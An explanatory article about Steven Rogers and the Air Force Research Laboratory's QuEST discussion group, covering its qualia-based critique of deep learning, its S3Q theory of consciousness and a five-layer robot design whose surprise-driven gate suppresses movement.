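# Steven Rogers, the QuEST Group and Machine Understanding at the Air Force Research Laboratory

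## Who is Steven Rogers, and what is QuEST?

Steven K. Rogers, who goes by "Cap", is a US Air Force senior scientist. He works on artificial intelligence at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the research organisation of the US Air Force and Space Force. He co-founded QuEST, short for Qualia Exploitation of Sensing (or Sensor) Technology, a research programme and the weekly discussion group that carries it on. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the colour a person sees or the pain of a stubbed toe. The group studies them because its members think the way conscious experience presents the world to a person holds clues to building machines that cope better with unfamiliar situations. Rogers also provides technical leadership to AFRL's in-house AI team, Autonomy Capability Team 3 (ACT3), whose website carries QuEST's talks.

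### Career

Rogers enlisted in 1973 and spent five years as a logistics specialist on the flight line, according to his official U.S. Air Force biography, *Dr. Steven K. Rogers* (December 2023 version). He earned a degree in electrical engineering and computer science from the University of Colorado in 1978, became an officer through a programme for enlisted airmen, and worked as a research engineer on a new programming language. He earned a master's degree in electro-optics in 1981 and a doctorate in electrical engineering in 1984. From 1984 to 1996 he taught at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the service's graduate school at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. There he directed research on identifying targets using data from several kinds of sensor, and worked on learning algorithms, which let a program improve from examples.

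AFRL says he served 20 years on active duty, 12 of them as a professor. But by the dates in the biography, he left the institute 23 years after enlisting, so he may have taught for the last few years as a civilian.

QuEST is critical of AI that engineers build only from data. Rogers himself was an early practitioner of neural networks, the learning programs loosely modelled on brain cells that underlie most of today's AI. In 1991 he published an introduction to them with Matthew Kabrisky, an Air Force professor and later a founding member of QuEST. In 1994 he was organising chair of the first world conference on computational intelligence held by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. His teaching years, however, ended well before the large networks of the 2010s and 2020s.

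After a year at Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation in Columbus, Ohio, Rogers ran Qualia Computing and its successor, CADx Systems, from 1997 to 2005. *Dr. Steven Rogers*, an undated speaker's biography from the Potomac Officers Club, describes their main product as computer-aided detection of breast cancer, which is software that helps a radiologist find signs of cancer on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The Air Force calls the company the leader in its field but gives no trial results or market figures. The name Qualia Computing shows that Rogers already had qualia in mind in 1997. In 2005 he founded his next firm, Quale LLC, named after the singular of qualia.

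He joined AFRL in 2006 as senior scientist for automatic target recognition and sensor fusion. Automatic target recognition software identifies objects of military interest in sensor data, and sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one picture. The U.S. Air Force's *Dr. Steven K. Rogers*, in its October 2009 version, describes him as the principal scientific authority in both fields, with a remit covering all Air Force aircraft, missile and space systems. By January 2022 he had a second title, senior scientist for autonomy. AFRL (2022) listed both titles when it announced that President Biden had chosen him for a Presidential Rank Award, an honour given each year to one per cent of senior career officials and scientists.

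### Too much data and fragile software

Rogers took charge of a field that had disappointed its intended users. Rogers, Sadowski and colleagues, including Kabrisky, wrote in *The life and death of ATR/sensor fusion and the hope for resurrection* (2008) that combat forces had needed working recognition and fusion systems ten years earlier, "but it did not happen".

Seven years later, Rogers explained the practical consequence to intelligence professionals and contractors in a June 2015 keynote at GEOINT, a Washington symposium on intelligence from maps and imagery. Defense One's *Humans, computers and the quest for Sensing as a Service* (2015) reported the talk. The armed services collect enormous amounts of data from radars, cameras and other sensors, many of them on unmanned aircraft. People do most of the analysis, and Rogers described this state of the art as "throwing people at the problem".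 Twice as much data therefore takes roughly twice as many analysts, a "linear relationship" that AFRL wanted to break.

Rogers wanted people and computers to share the work. One of his examples came from chess. Some time after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the website Playchess.com held a tournament in which people teamed up with computers, and mid-level players won it rather than grandmasters. Rogers concluded that a good process for dividing the work can matter more than having the best player or the best machine. His second example was his own company. He said people recognise some signs of breast cancer better than computers do, and computers are much better at detecting others. The firm built its product around that division.

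Rogers said researchers had become good at automating the production of routine intelligence products and were making gradual progress with tracking. A program that could reliably pick out possible targets in sensor data was still a long way off, and he joked that research on it was "job security". He presented QuEST, which studied the possibility of an artificially conscious computer, as one of the programmes meant to overcome these limits. He also told the contractors in the room that AFRL was counting on them for major breakthroughs.

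In the introduction to AFRL's *QuEST Talk Archives*, the group attributes the failures of existing recognition software to what engineers assume when they build it. Engineers usually try to record the physical attributes of a scene as accurately as possible, then pass that record to a program or a human operator for a decision. QuEST calls this record an objective representation. The approach assumes that every sensor is perfect and identical to the others, but small differences in manufacture change what each one picks up. It also requires developers to know in advance everything the system will meet and how the data will vary under every operating condition. When conditions shift slightly, the software can reach a completely different conclusion. For instance, a program that has learned to find trucks in clear summer images might miss the same trucks under snow.

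The group thinks animals cope with imperfect sensors and changing surroundings because their brains build a subjective representation, which depends on the animal's own senses, situation and purposes and need not match the physical facts. The group is right about a familiar weakness of recognition software, but its claim about brains is a hypothesis, and it offers no experiment in the introduction to support it. The group also complains at the start of the introduction that half a century of work has produced nothing resembling a general-purpose solution. That is hard to maintain now that a single language model can write software, answer medical questions and solve research problems in mathematics.

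### Representation, world model and qualia

Three terms recur throughout the group's writing. A *representation* is the internal form in which a person or machine holds information about the world. The same facts can be represented in different ways. A thermometer on a terrace represents the afternoon heat as "31 degrees", while a person sitting beside it may represent it as "too hot to stay out here". The person's representation is less accurate but more useful for deciding whether to go indoors.

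A *world model* is an agent's internal model of its surroundings, which it can use to predict what will happen. A person walking to the bathroom in the dark uses one to predict that the door will be where it was and that a step to the left will hit the bed frame. AFRL describes a very general world model as one that can predict the results of the agent's own actions and of other events around it.

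*Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience. Philosophers usually illustrate the word with simple sensations such as the redness of a ripe tomato, and the group similarly uses the redness of a car. But the group applies the word to any distinguishable part of the world model that a person is aware of. In a June 2025 session, Rogers sorted qualia into perceptions of the outside world, bodily sensations such as an itch, felt reactions such as fear or regret, moods, and "qualia about qualia", which include the sense of confidence and the "aha" of understanding a sentence. Thoughts are also made of qualia in this usage, so the group's claims about qualia often cover much of what other writers would call thinking.

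The group hopes to build a system that combines what these terms describe. It would detect and tell apart the things around it and include itself in its picture of the world. It would also form a theory of mind, a working estimate of what others feel and intend. This is a goal, and the archive's introduction does not present a finished system that meets it.

### The weekly meetings

The group meets every Friday. A typical entry in the archive gives a topic, an abstract and something to read beforehand. Some speakers come from outside the Air Force. In January 2025 Paola Malerba, a mathematician at Ohio State University who studies the sleeping brain, spoke about its rhythms. In April the guest was Russell Eberhart, who with James Kennedy developed particle swarm optimisation, a method that moves many candidate solutions through a space of possibilities and adjusts each one using the best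 results others have found. AFRL's own staff also present, among them the psychologist Robert Patterson, who described experiments on how people acquire intuition without noticing that they are learning.

Students also give talks. At one meeting in August 2025, an exercise-science undergraduate compared human pain with the stress and mechanical damage that sensors detect in uncrewed combat aircraft, and asked whether the comparison could help engineers make the aircraft more resilient. At the same meeting, a community-college student applied category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to job scheduling. Some weeks have no main speaker, and members bring their own questions.

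The subjects range from the philosophy of mind to Air Force work. In May 2025 members had required reading on neural theories of consciousness to prepare for a workshop on medical care for the wounded. The next month Kevin Schmidt, ACT3's senior neuroscientist, used an attempt on Aconcagua, the highest mountain in the Americas, to discuss decisions under extreme conditions. The climbers had taken tests of memory and reaction time on a tablet at camps above 18,000 feet, to explore whether thin air harms deliberate reasoning more than intuition. The account of the climb includes no interpretation of the scores, because nobody had collected them systematically. The archive mostly records what the group was reading and wondering about, and only occasionally a finished experiment.

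The group's first meeting each January is a lecture in memory of Kabrisky, which restates QuEST's terms and aims for newcomers. AFRL's *Kabrisky Memorial Lecture 2025* (2025) credits him with theories of how the brain recognises objects by sight, research on motion sickness in astronauts, and early work on speech recognition. He also helped lead the engineers who built a breast-cancer detection system in the 1990s. AFRL's page is a tribute, and it calls that system the most accurate in the world, again without saying what it was compared with. The lecture is to some degree a collective effort, because Rogers had circulated an outline the month before and asked members what to add.

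According to the 2025 lecture, the group wants to improve the decisions that people and machines make together, especially when something unexpected happens. It also wants a mathematical way to judge whether a particular team of people and computer aids can understand a situation well enough to make a decision, or needs more or different members. The lecture also presents the group's theory of consciousness, S3Q, which holds that conscious representations are simulated, situated and structurally coherent.

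### Origin, official standing and present state

AFRL gives no founding date for QuEST in the archive or in its description of the 2025 lecture, though the lecture's topics include "The start of QuEST". The programme was running by June 2015, when Rogers described it at GEOINT. It appears in his official biography of December 2023 but not in the October 2009 version. This may mean that QuEST began between 2009 and 2015, but an informal seminar could have met for years before being included in an official biography.

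QuEST is still partly informal. A notice on the ACT3 page, which also carries AFRL's *QuEST EVENT* announcement of July 2025, attributes the views in the talks to their authors alone, not to the US government, the Department of Defense or either service. It describes the series as an "academic seminar" for discussing publicly available science. A statement by a QuEST speaker is therefore not evidence of Air Force policy. But the group does have ties to the Air Force, which lists QuEST in Rogers' biography as his personal research, and senior people from ACT3 take part. In AFRL's *2023 Autonomous Horizons II, Part 1* (2024), a recorded session, Rogers discussed a 2019 Air Force publication on autonomy with the team's chief technology officer, its chief scientist and Schmidt.

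The last meeting in the archive took place on 29 August 2025 and was about combining neural networks with systems that reason by explicit rules. Recordings posted since then do not show that the group still meets. For example, AFRL's *Quantum Models of Cognition and Decision* (2026), posted in May 2026, is a recording of a guest talk from September 2024.

In 2022, Rogers's post in target recognition was in AFRL's Sensors Directorate. AFRL (2026) announced in April that it had merged that directorate with two others to form an Information and Spectrum Warfare Directorate, in its largest reorganisation for nearly 30 years. The latest evidence of Rogers's post is a report of 28 July 2026, in which AFRL (2026) quoted him as its "senior scientist for AI enabled autonomy". The report describes an ACT3 experiment in which a neural network controlled the orientation of a small satellite in orbit.

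## What does QuEST mean by understanding, and what does it say deep learning lacks?

QuEST directs its criticism mainly at deep learning, the method behind most current AI, in which engineers train neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. The group thinks these networks acquire knowledge too slowly and hold it in too rigid a form. This criticism depends on how the group defines knowledge and intelligence.

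### Intelligence, knowledge and meaning

At a session on 17 January 2025, which AFRL lists as a second take on that year's Kabrisky lecture, the group defined intelligence as an agent's ability to create knowledge, store it, and access and apply it appropriately to accomplish tasks. A system can do some of these things without the others. A tax program, for example, stores and applies many rules, but people have to write every new one. The definition does not mention consciousness, and the group says it does "not conflate intelligence with qualia", although it thinks qualia help people and animals create knowledge.

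In the same session the group listed experience, thinking, sensing and culture as sources of knowledge. The outline of the lecture a week earlier, which AFRL published with the recording, instead lists evolution, experience, culture and machines. A foal that can stand soon after birth has knowledge from evolution in this sense, and a child whose parents warn it about hot stoves has knowledge from culture. The outline also mentions "Machine-Machine Culture", which presumably means machines sharing what they have learned with each other, as when one drone learns to recognise a new decoy and sends the result to the rest of the fleet.

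Rogers spoke at an Institute of Navigation workshop on autonomous systems in early 2018. GPS World's *Ask an artificially intelligent question…* reported his prediction that most future knowledge on Earth would come from "machines extracting it from the environment". He also said that existing methods for making sense of data were not keeping pace with the growth of knowledge.

Rogers also defined knowledge for the workshop as whatever an autonomous system uses to generate the meaning of an "observable", which is something its sensors pick up. Suppose a drone's infrared camera picks up a warm patch on the bonnet of a parked lorry. The drone's software can take this to mean that someone drove the lorry recently, but only if it includes the fact that engines stay warm after use. This defines knowledge by what it does, and it allows the same reading to have different meanings for different systems.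 But Rogers did not define meaning separately in the remarks that GPS World quotes, so we cannot use his definition to decide whether a program that labels an image "lorry" has generated a meaning or only a label.

### Understanding

The QuEST talk archive, which runs from September 2023 to August 2025, does not define understanding. The closest it comes is Rogers' description of the "aha" quale, the feeling a person has when they understand a sentence. Engineers cannot use this description to check whether a machine has understood something, and people often have the feeling when they are mistaken.

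Another approach would define understanding relative to a task and an evaluator. A machine would understand a situation, for a particular job, if the evaluator had good reason to expect it to do the job acceptably. The archive has no definition of this kind either, but some of the group's work is similar. The group aims to judge whether a team of people and computers can represent a situation well enough to make a particular decision, which is already a standard relative to a task.

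A talk in April 2025 came closer to including an evaluator. Russell Eberhart and the data scientist Doyle Groves described using particle swarm optimisation to improve a program that finds topics in large amounts of text. According to AFRL, some of their targets were numerical, such as the share of the source material that the topics explained. Others depended on users' reactions to the output, with questions such as "Do I feel informed?" The speakers said thresholds of the second kind were harder to define. They are also easier to meet wrongly, because a fluent report can make readers feel informed even when it is false. The previous summer, a psychology student working with Rogers had looked for ways to measure the intelligence of teams of people and machines, but the abstract does not describe a finished test.

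### Objective and subjective representations

The outline that Rogers circulated in December 2024 separates several problems in AI. Engineers have to choose a language for representing the world, encode a model in that language, and get the machine to draw conclusions from the model. The group wants the language and the model to be more like qualia, but thinks qualia have little to do with drawing conclusions. It therefore objects mainly to the form in which a deep learning network holds knowledge, and less to how the network reasons with it.

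According to the group, objective representations assume identical sensors and complete training data. A simplified example shows how both assumptions can fail together. Suppose engineers want a program to tell green military lorries from tan civilian ones. Their camera measures the brightness of each colour on a scale from 0 to 255. In the training pictures, a typical green lorry measures 90 in red and 110 in green, and a typical tan lorry measures 150 in red and 130 in green. The program learns to subtract red from green and to report a military lorry whenever the result is positive. The green lorry scores 20 and the tan one scores −20, so the rule separates them easily.

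The engineers then move the program to a second camera, which is 25 per cent more sensitive to red. The green lorry's red measurement rises to 112.5 and its score falls to −2.5. The program now reports a civilian lorry, although the lorry has not changed. Training reduced the program's errors on the engineers' pictures but did not guarantee that it would classify different pictures correctly.

One remedy is to compare the lorry with something else in the same picture. A grey road measures 100 in both colours on the first camera, and 125 in red and 100 in green on the second. Dividing the lorry's measurements by the road's gives 0.9 for red and 1.1 for green on both cameras, so a rule that uses these ratios works with either one.

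This is close to what the group means by a subjective representation, because the program describes the lorry relative to its own sensor and surroundings. But the ratios also describe the lorry's paint more accurately than the raw measurements do, because they cancel out the camera's quirks. In this case the program becomes more robust by becoming more accurate, which does not fit the group's view that robust decisions need representations free from fidelity to physics.

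The group also makes the stronger claim that brains do not aim at accuracy at all. In July 2025 it suggested that people do not store memories as recordings but generate them afresh each time, within a world model whose objective "is not accuracy but is...?" The abstract leaves the question open. AFRL gives a possible answer in an entry from May 2024, which says that conscious representations suitably balance stability, consistency and usefulness. To train a machine this way, an engineer would need to measure and weight each of those qualities, and the entry does not explain how.

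The group also says that all current approaches start from objective representations. This describes older recognition software, which compared sensor readings with physical models of a target, better than it describes deep learning. A deep network learns features that help with its task and can discard much of the physical detail in a picture, so its internal representation already depends on that task. But the representation is usually not tied to a particular sensor or body, since engineers can copy a trained network onto thousands of machines.

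### Brittleness in the QuEST talks

Several QuEST speakers have explained why they think AI systems are brittle, meaning they fail when conditions change slightly. They spoke between 2023 and early 2025, and much of the technology they described is now old.

Patryk Laurent, a neuroscientist and the chief science officer of the start-up Scenera, spoke in October 2024 about why robots with cameras struggle even to follow a green ball around a room. Changes in lighting alter how the ball looks, and movement blurs it. A camera's sensitivity to colour can also drift as its sensor heats up, so the colour shift in the lorry example can happen within a single camera. Laurent argued that there are far too many such effects for experts to write rules for them all.

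He also argued that feedforward networks cannot learn these effects. A feedforward network passes information only from input to output. If it receives one picture at a time, it has no memory of the previous picture. Many of the effects only become apparent over time or across a whole scene, as when all the shadows point the same way.

Laurent's alternative came from a one-year project at Brain Corporation, with funding from the US military research agency DARPA, which he and his colleagues published in 2016. Their network was recurrent, meaning it had feedback connections, so earlier frames of a video could affect how it processed later ones. Each part learned by predicting its own input. The next frames of the video supplied the right answers, so nobody had to label the pictures. Local predictions also helped with a common problem in training deep networks, where the signal used to correct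 errors can fade as it travels back through many layers. The team measured how well the network tracked objects, then tried it in virtual and physical robots. Laurent gave no scores in the abstract that AFRL published. His argument is narrower than QuEST's, because his solution was another neural network that learned from data.

In an October 2023 talk, Chou Hung, a programme manager at the US Army Research Office, described a project that offers some experimental support for copying the brain. Researchers at National Tsing-Hua University in Taiwan were working on scenes with both very bright and very dark areas. They wrote an algorithm that imitates how brain circuits are thought to combine brightness and shape cues, and used it to process images before passing them to a standard object-detection network. Hung said early results showed that this helped the system locate naturally hidden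 objects in dense foliage, but the abstract does not include a figure for the improvement.

Trevor Bihl, a senior research engineer in AFRL's Sensors Directorate, discussed a different weakness in February 2025. Engineers often use transfer learning, which adapts a network trained for one task to another. Bihl considered many such methods too reflexive, and thought that analogy might come closer to the way people generalise. In an analogy, a person uses a familiar case to make sense of an unfamiliar one, as when someone who knows how a canal lock works quickly grasps why an airlock has two doors. In the image-based methods Bihl described, a program matches objects or parts in one picture to their counterparts in another. One of the readings was a 2023 paper on visual analogy that he had written with Taylor Webb and others. Bihl noted that most demonstrations of analogy by machines had used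 language, and that work on images was still limited.

Douglas Lenat thought AI needed a foundation of common sense. He ran Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, a long-running project to write down everyday knowledge in a form a computer can reason with. AFRL's *Dr. Doug Lenat* (2024) is a recording of the talk he gave to QuEST in March 2023. In one demonstration he asked whether an upside-down coffee cup can hold hot coffee. A system like Cyc can work this out from general rules, such as that an open container holds liquid only if its opening faces up. Lenat's team found ordinary first-order logic too limited for everyday knowledge and developed a richer language called CycL.

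The weakness of this approach is how much work it takes. One listener recalled Lenat saying that the team had entered the knowledge of *Romeo and Juliet* mostly by hand. Another asked whether language models, which can write code, could write new pieces of Cyc. Lenat wanted to use language models to get closer to automatic understanding of ordinary language.

These speakers agree that AI systems have been brittle but disagree about what to add. Laurent wanted feedback and memory, Bihl wanted analogy, and Lenat wanted explicit knowledge. None of their proposals requires a machine to have anything like qualia, so the talks support QuEST's criticism of AI much better than its proposed solution.

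### More data instead of a new representation

A common reply to the group is that larger networks trained on more varied data are more flexible. In the lorry example, engineers could randomly alter the colours of the training pictures, as they often do, so that the program could not rely on one camera's measurements. This approach works best when the engineers have anticipated the relevant change, or when the data is varied enough to include it anyway. Varied data is easier to get with ordinary photographs, which are plentiful, than with radar images of rare military equipment.

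QuEST discussed the case for scale in July 2025, when Mia Kollia, ACT3's chief of AI alignment, led a session on a model called Centaur. Its developers had trained an existing language model further on more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They hoped it would be a step towards a unified theory of how people think. Kollia pointed out that more data had brought better and more general performance in many fields. But she thought that supplies of high-quality data and power were reaching their limits, and that AI might need new architectures. Any such limits had not stopped models from improving greatly by late 2026.

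Kollia also suggested that people may themselves be pattern-matching machines, with a lifetime of experience as their data. If so, part of the gap between people and networks could be due to experience. Centaur is weak evidence for this. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics had found the model could remember far too many digits and respond with superhuman speed. A model can therefore predict many human choices without working the way people do. This matters more for a theory of the mind than for an engineer who only wants a reliable machine.

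For the same session, members were to read "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton. According to a report in The Tech (2026) on a lecture Sutton gave at MIT, the essay argues that methods that improve with more computing power end up far ahead of methods that rely on knowledge programmed in by researchers. This argument is a serious problem for QuEST, because a representation modelled on human experience looks like the kind of human knowledge that Sutton advises against building in. The group could reply that it would design only the form of the representation and let the machine learn the content. Testing that reply would require comparing systems with and without such a representation as data and computing power increase. The archive includes no such comparison.

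### General-purpose AI in 2026

GPS World reported that Rogers divided the history of AI into three waves in his 2018 talk. The first, in the 1960s and 1970s, used complex algorithms and little data. In the second, from the mid-1980s, simpler programs learned to classify things from large amounts of data. The third would produce AI that had learned how to teach itself and could explain itself, adapt to context and answer unexpected queries. *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) also describes waves of AI and gives deep learning as an example of the second. The January 2025 Kabrisky lecture described the third wave only as "TBD" (to be determined).

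Today's language models meet part of Rogers' 2018 description. They answer questions nobody prepared them for, on almost any subject, and adapt their answers to the context a user provides. They can also explain their answers, though the explanations do not always accurately describe how the model reached them.

Researchers have also used language models to direct robots. This range of uses counts against the group's complaint that AI has nothing like a general-purpose solution. It doesn't weaken the narrower complaint that a small change in a sensor can make a system fail, because a model that handles many kinds of task may still misread pictures from an overheating camera.

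### Learning after deployment

The group's criticism still has some force when it comes to storing new knowledge. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel made a similar point in 2022. They objected that engineers fix a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, before releasing it, so the weights stay the same however many unfamiliar inputs the network receives. They argued that no system with a finite ability to learn could be meaningfully intelligent if it worked like this.

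Engineers have a good reason for keeping the weights fixed. When a network learns something new, it can abruptly lose much of what it learned before. ACT3 interns have also studied this problem, called catastrophic interference. Sutton wants to build agents that keep learning despite it. In *The OaK Architecture* (2025), published by the Canadian AI institute Amii, he says that AI has largely "lost its way" and needs continual learning, world models and planning. That is close to what QuEST wants, though Sutton opposes building in human knowledge.

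OaK is Sutton's design for such an agent. All its parts keep learning, and it continually forms new abstractions from its experience. It also learns a separate step size for each weight, which controls how much that weight changes after an error. In principle, it could protect useful old knowledge by changing some weights only slightly while others change quickly. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience, as they explain in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. This gives them a commercial interest in the idea that current models learn too little after release, and a design alone cannot show that their alternative will work better.

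A model with fixed weights can still use new information. If a user tells it that a camera exaggerates red, it can allow for that in the rest of the conversation, and software can save the fact as a note for later. QuEST's definition of intelligence does not require an agent to store its knowledge in a particular place, so notes might count, just as a person's notebook might. But notes work best for facts that someone can state. An analyst who has studied thousands of radar images may recognise a vehicle without being able to explain how, and that kind of skill is much harder to give a machine in a note.

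## Why does QuEST think a machine needs something like consciousness, and can that be tested?

QuEST thinks that evolution has already found a way to keep adding knowledge to a working mind, and that qualia are part of it. If so, a machine whose representations had the same structure could go on learning as people do. Parts of this argument can be tested, and in September 2026 several people who had spoken at QuEST published a design for doing so. Whether such a machine would feel anything is a separate and much harder question.

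### The "cash value" of qualia

The group calls the practical benefit of qualia their "cash value", which AFRL described in January 2025 as creating and maintaining the knowledge in an agent's world model. For example, a cyclist on a familiar route to work steers and brakes mostly without noticing. One morning a new barrier blocks the path. On the group's account, the cyclist's brain represents the barrier as qualia in order to update its model of the route, and the cyclist therefore experiences seeing it. So the next day the cyclist knows to take another street.

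The group reasons that an animal in a changing world needs more kinds of knowledge than it could store in advance. It must therefore build complex representations from simpler ones, a point the group takes from the AI pioneer Allen Newell. A memory that lets the animal recombine pieces of its experience helps it do this, even if that memory records events inaccurately. The group proposes that qualia evolved as an innovation in memory for this purpose.

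Conscious experience has a fairly small role in this account. The group thinks people deliberate outside their qualia, using a vocabulary of thought with the same structure as qualia, and experience qualia only when they are creating knowledge. This fits the group's refusal to equate intelligence with qualia. A machine would need that structure, but the group leaves open whether it would also need conscious experience.

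The main difficulty is that people also learn without being aware of it. *Ten Testable Properties of Consciousness* gives the example of procedural memory, which stores skills. Parts of the brain such as the cerebellum support it without awareness. QuEST discussed a similar problem in April 2024. When a person sees the same picture again, the outer layer of the brain responds less strongly, whether or not the person is aware of the repetition. AFRL's abstract acknowledges that the brain may therefore update long-term knowledge outside awareness. It raises the questions of how to reconcile this with the cash value of consciousness and how the group might use the effect to test its theory, but does not propose an experiment.

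In January 2024 the group said that nonconscious learning typically takes hundreds of trials and transfers poorly to new situations, whereas conscious learning transfers well. This narrower claim would be easier to defend, but Robert Patterson's work on intuition, which AFRL summarised in June 2025, complicates it. His participants passively watched sequences of objects while seeming to move through a simulated landscape, and later made intuitive decisions about related sequences. What they learned transferred fully to a flat display, but learning on the flat display did not transfer back.

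### Blindsight and memory

People with blindsight cannot consciously see objects in part of their visual field because of damage to the visual cortex. But when researchers ask them to point at an object there, or guess something about it, they do better than chance. AFRL's outline of the 2025 Kabrisky lecture mentions blindsight under the question of whether qualia are the whole story, and later proposes applying the cash-value account to a blindsight patient, but does not include the result. Presumably the group would say that the patient can use visual information to point at a cup but cannot add "there is a cup on the left" to their world model in the normal way.

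Blindsight shows that some useful vision does not require experience. It is weaker evidence that experience creates knowledge, because the damage also removes much of the brain's normal visual processing. That loss alone might cause a patient to learn less about the cup.

The group relies on an opinion article by a neurologist, a philosopher and a psychologist to link consciousness with memory. In *Consciousness as a Memory System*, Budson, Richman and Kensinger (2022) argue that consciousness first evolved as part of episodic memory, the memory of particular events. Episodic memory is prone to errors, but it lets people combine past events to plan for the future. Someone who remembers finding berries near a cave, and another time meeting a bear there, can imagine meeting the bear on the next trip for berries.

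Their theory would also explain why consciousness is slow. In some experiments, people took about half a second to become aware of a stimulus, but a professional baseball player has only about an eighth of a second after the pitch to decide whether to swing. Budson and colleagues conclude that the player's brain decides unconsciously and that the player's experience of deciding is a memory of that decision. They explain some illusions in the same way. If an experimenter quickly taps a person's wrist, then the skin near the elbow, then the shoulder, the person feels taps hopping up the arm. The brain cannot place the hops between wrist and elbow until the elbow taps arrive, but this is not a problem if the experience is a memory formed slightly later.

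Madan (2023), in *Memory and Consciousness*, replied that consciousness and episodic memory can occur separately. People with severe amnesia, such as the patient H.M., remained conscious after losing the ability to form new episodic memories. Budson and colleagues accept this. Madan also argued that people and animals may use memories of events without consciously recalling them. The amnesia cases matter for QuEST because they show that having qualia is not enough to create lasting knowledge of events. The brain also needs working machinery to store that knowledge, and an engineer might be able to build the machinery without the qualia.

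### One representation for quick and deliberate thought

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Since at least January 2024, QuEST has explored the idea that both share a single representation. A chess player may spot one threat instantly and work out another move by move, but on this view both processes use the same internal description of the board. This would help an engineer because whatever a machine worked out slowly would be in a form its quick reactions could use.

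Budson and colleagues do not seem to share this view, and their theory does not depend on it. They accept the division between System 1 and System 2 and add that memory made System 2 possible. The view is also in tension with *Representational Tenets for Memory Athletics* (Schmidt, Larue and colleagues, 2023), which Rogers co-wrote. That paper describes two learning systems that store "parallel representations" of what a person has learned. The conscious system can learn from one event, while the nonconscious one needs repetition and becomes fast but inflexible. The paper also criticises older theories for assuming a single learning system, which made it hard to explain, for example, how an expert waiter could remember many tables' orders despite interruptions.

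The group had not settled the matter by July 2025, when it asked whether people have one memory system, two, many or none. The single-representation idea will be hard to test until the group says what would count as two representations. At the December 2024 planning session, a member asked how to tell whether a representation is "qualia compliant" and requested examples of some that are and some that are not, but AFRL's entry does not include any.

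### The S3Q theory

*What is it Like to Be a Bot* (Schmidt, Culbertson and colleagues, 2021) presents S3Q as a theory of consciousness that could also guide machine design. Rogers is listed last among its seven authors. The 2023 paper on memory applies the theory to a specific task and suggests how the brain might carry it out.

The task is Speed Cards, in which competitors memorise the order of a shuffled deck as quickly as possible. Nelson Dellis, a memory champion and co-author of the paper, has done it in 40.65 seconds. He associates every card with a person, an action and an object. The five of clubs, for instance, is Eric Clapton playing a guitar. He turns each group of three cards into one scene, using the person from the first card, the action from the second and the object from the third. If the five of clubs is followed by cards that stand for dunking and a pizza, he imagines Clapton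 dunking a pizza. He places each scene at a stop on an imagined walk through his old high school. Seventeen stops hold 51 cards, and he works out the last one by elimination.

This method illustrates the three parts of the theory:

- *Simulated* means that the brain generates the experience from an internal model. Dellis is sitting at a table, but he pictures a school. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the brain predicts each stop from the one before through pattern completion, in which part of a memory brings back the rest.
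- *Situated* means that each quale gets its meaning from its relationships to others. Clapton and the pizza are useful because they belong to one scene at one stop. The proposed mechanism involves brain rhythms. Slow waves in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, would represent the stop, and faster waves elsewhere would attach the person, action and object to it.
- *Structurally coherent* means that the model matches reality closely enough to guide action. Dellis's scenes look nothing like playing cards, but he must be able to turn each one back into the right three cards. He therefore avoids similar images. He has two basketball players in his system, and one dribbles while the other dunks. The paper suggests that practice strengthens useful connections between brain cells and weeds out pairings that cause confusion.

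*What is it Like to Be a Bot* proposes that a suitable balance of these properties gives an agent the flexibility to cope with rapid change. It reports no experiment and gives no way to measure the balance. This makes the theory hard to refute, because if a machine with all three properties failed, a supporter could say that its designers got the balance wrong.

The 2023 paper also reports no experiment but proposes two. One would add a sound to each card's person, action and object, so that a deck needed only 13 scenes. The paper predicts that competitors would memorise faster but make more mistakes, since they would have more similar items to keep apart. The other would change how the cards look, for example by printing "three of clubs" in words. If experts link the familiar picture on a card directly to an image, unfamiliar designs should slow them down. Dellis does hesitate with French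 cards, which have different letters for the jack, queen and king.

Neither experiment would do much to distinguish S3Q from other theories. Researchers already knew that people can hold fewer items in mind when the items are hard to tell apart, and many accounts of expertise predict that well-practised skills are fast but rigid.

### A design for machine qualia

*From S3Q Theory to Implementation* (Grinberg, Schleisman and colleagues, 2026) turns the theory into a design for a machine. Its nine authors include Kevin Schmidt and two people whose QuEST talks appear above, Patryk Laurent and Doyle Groves. Rogers is not an author. The paper credits ACT3 with much of its inspiration and says no organisation funded the work.

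The design has five layers. Suppose it controls a robot arm with a camera, facing a table with a ball on it.

1. The first layer divides the camera's picture into objects and gives each one a *slot*, a list of numbers for features such as position, shape, colour and motion. It also measures how closely each object's behaviour depends on the robot's own commands.
2. The second layer labels the slots that depend most on those commands as "self" and the rest as "world". It also trains a *forward model*, which the whole system shares. Given a slot and an action, the forward model predicts the slot's next state and how uncertain that prediction is.
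3. The third layer fills in missing information. If the robot hears barking and glimpses a tail behind a fence, this layer can complete the pattern and infer a dog.
4. The fourth layer uses the forward model to try out actions in imagination, while a gate holds back the robot's movements.
5. The fifth layer compares predictions with what the camera sees, and chooses how to respond when they differ.

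The main components come from published work, and the paper's contribution is how it combines them. The paper also speculates that dreams arise when the gate holds back most of a sleeping agent's movement signals and the rest prompt the third layer to fill in a scene.

### How the robot decides to pause

When an object does not behave as predicted, the robot divides the size of its error, e, by the uncertainty of the prediction, σ. The result is its surprise:

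ε = e/σ

It calculates this for every slot and uses the largest value. The gate then turns surprise into a level of suppression between 0 and 1:

g = 1/(1 + exp(−κ(ε − θ)))

Here θ is the surprise at which the gate is half closed, and κ sets how sharply it closes around that point. If the robot's command is u, its motors receive (1 − g)u.

The paper does not give values for κ and θ, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose both equal 2, nothing else is suppressing movement, and the ball ends up 0.6 units from where the robot predicted.

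| | Confident prediction | Uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Error, e | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Uncertainty, σ | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Surprise, ε | 3 | 1 |
| Suppression, g | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Share of the command that gets through | 12% | 88% |

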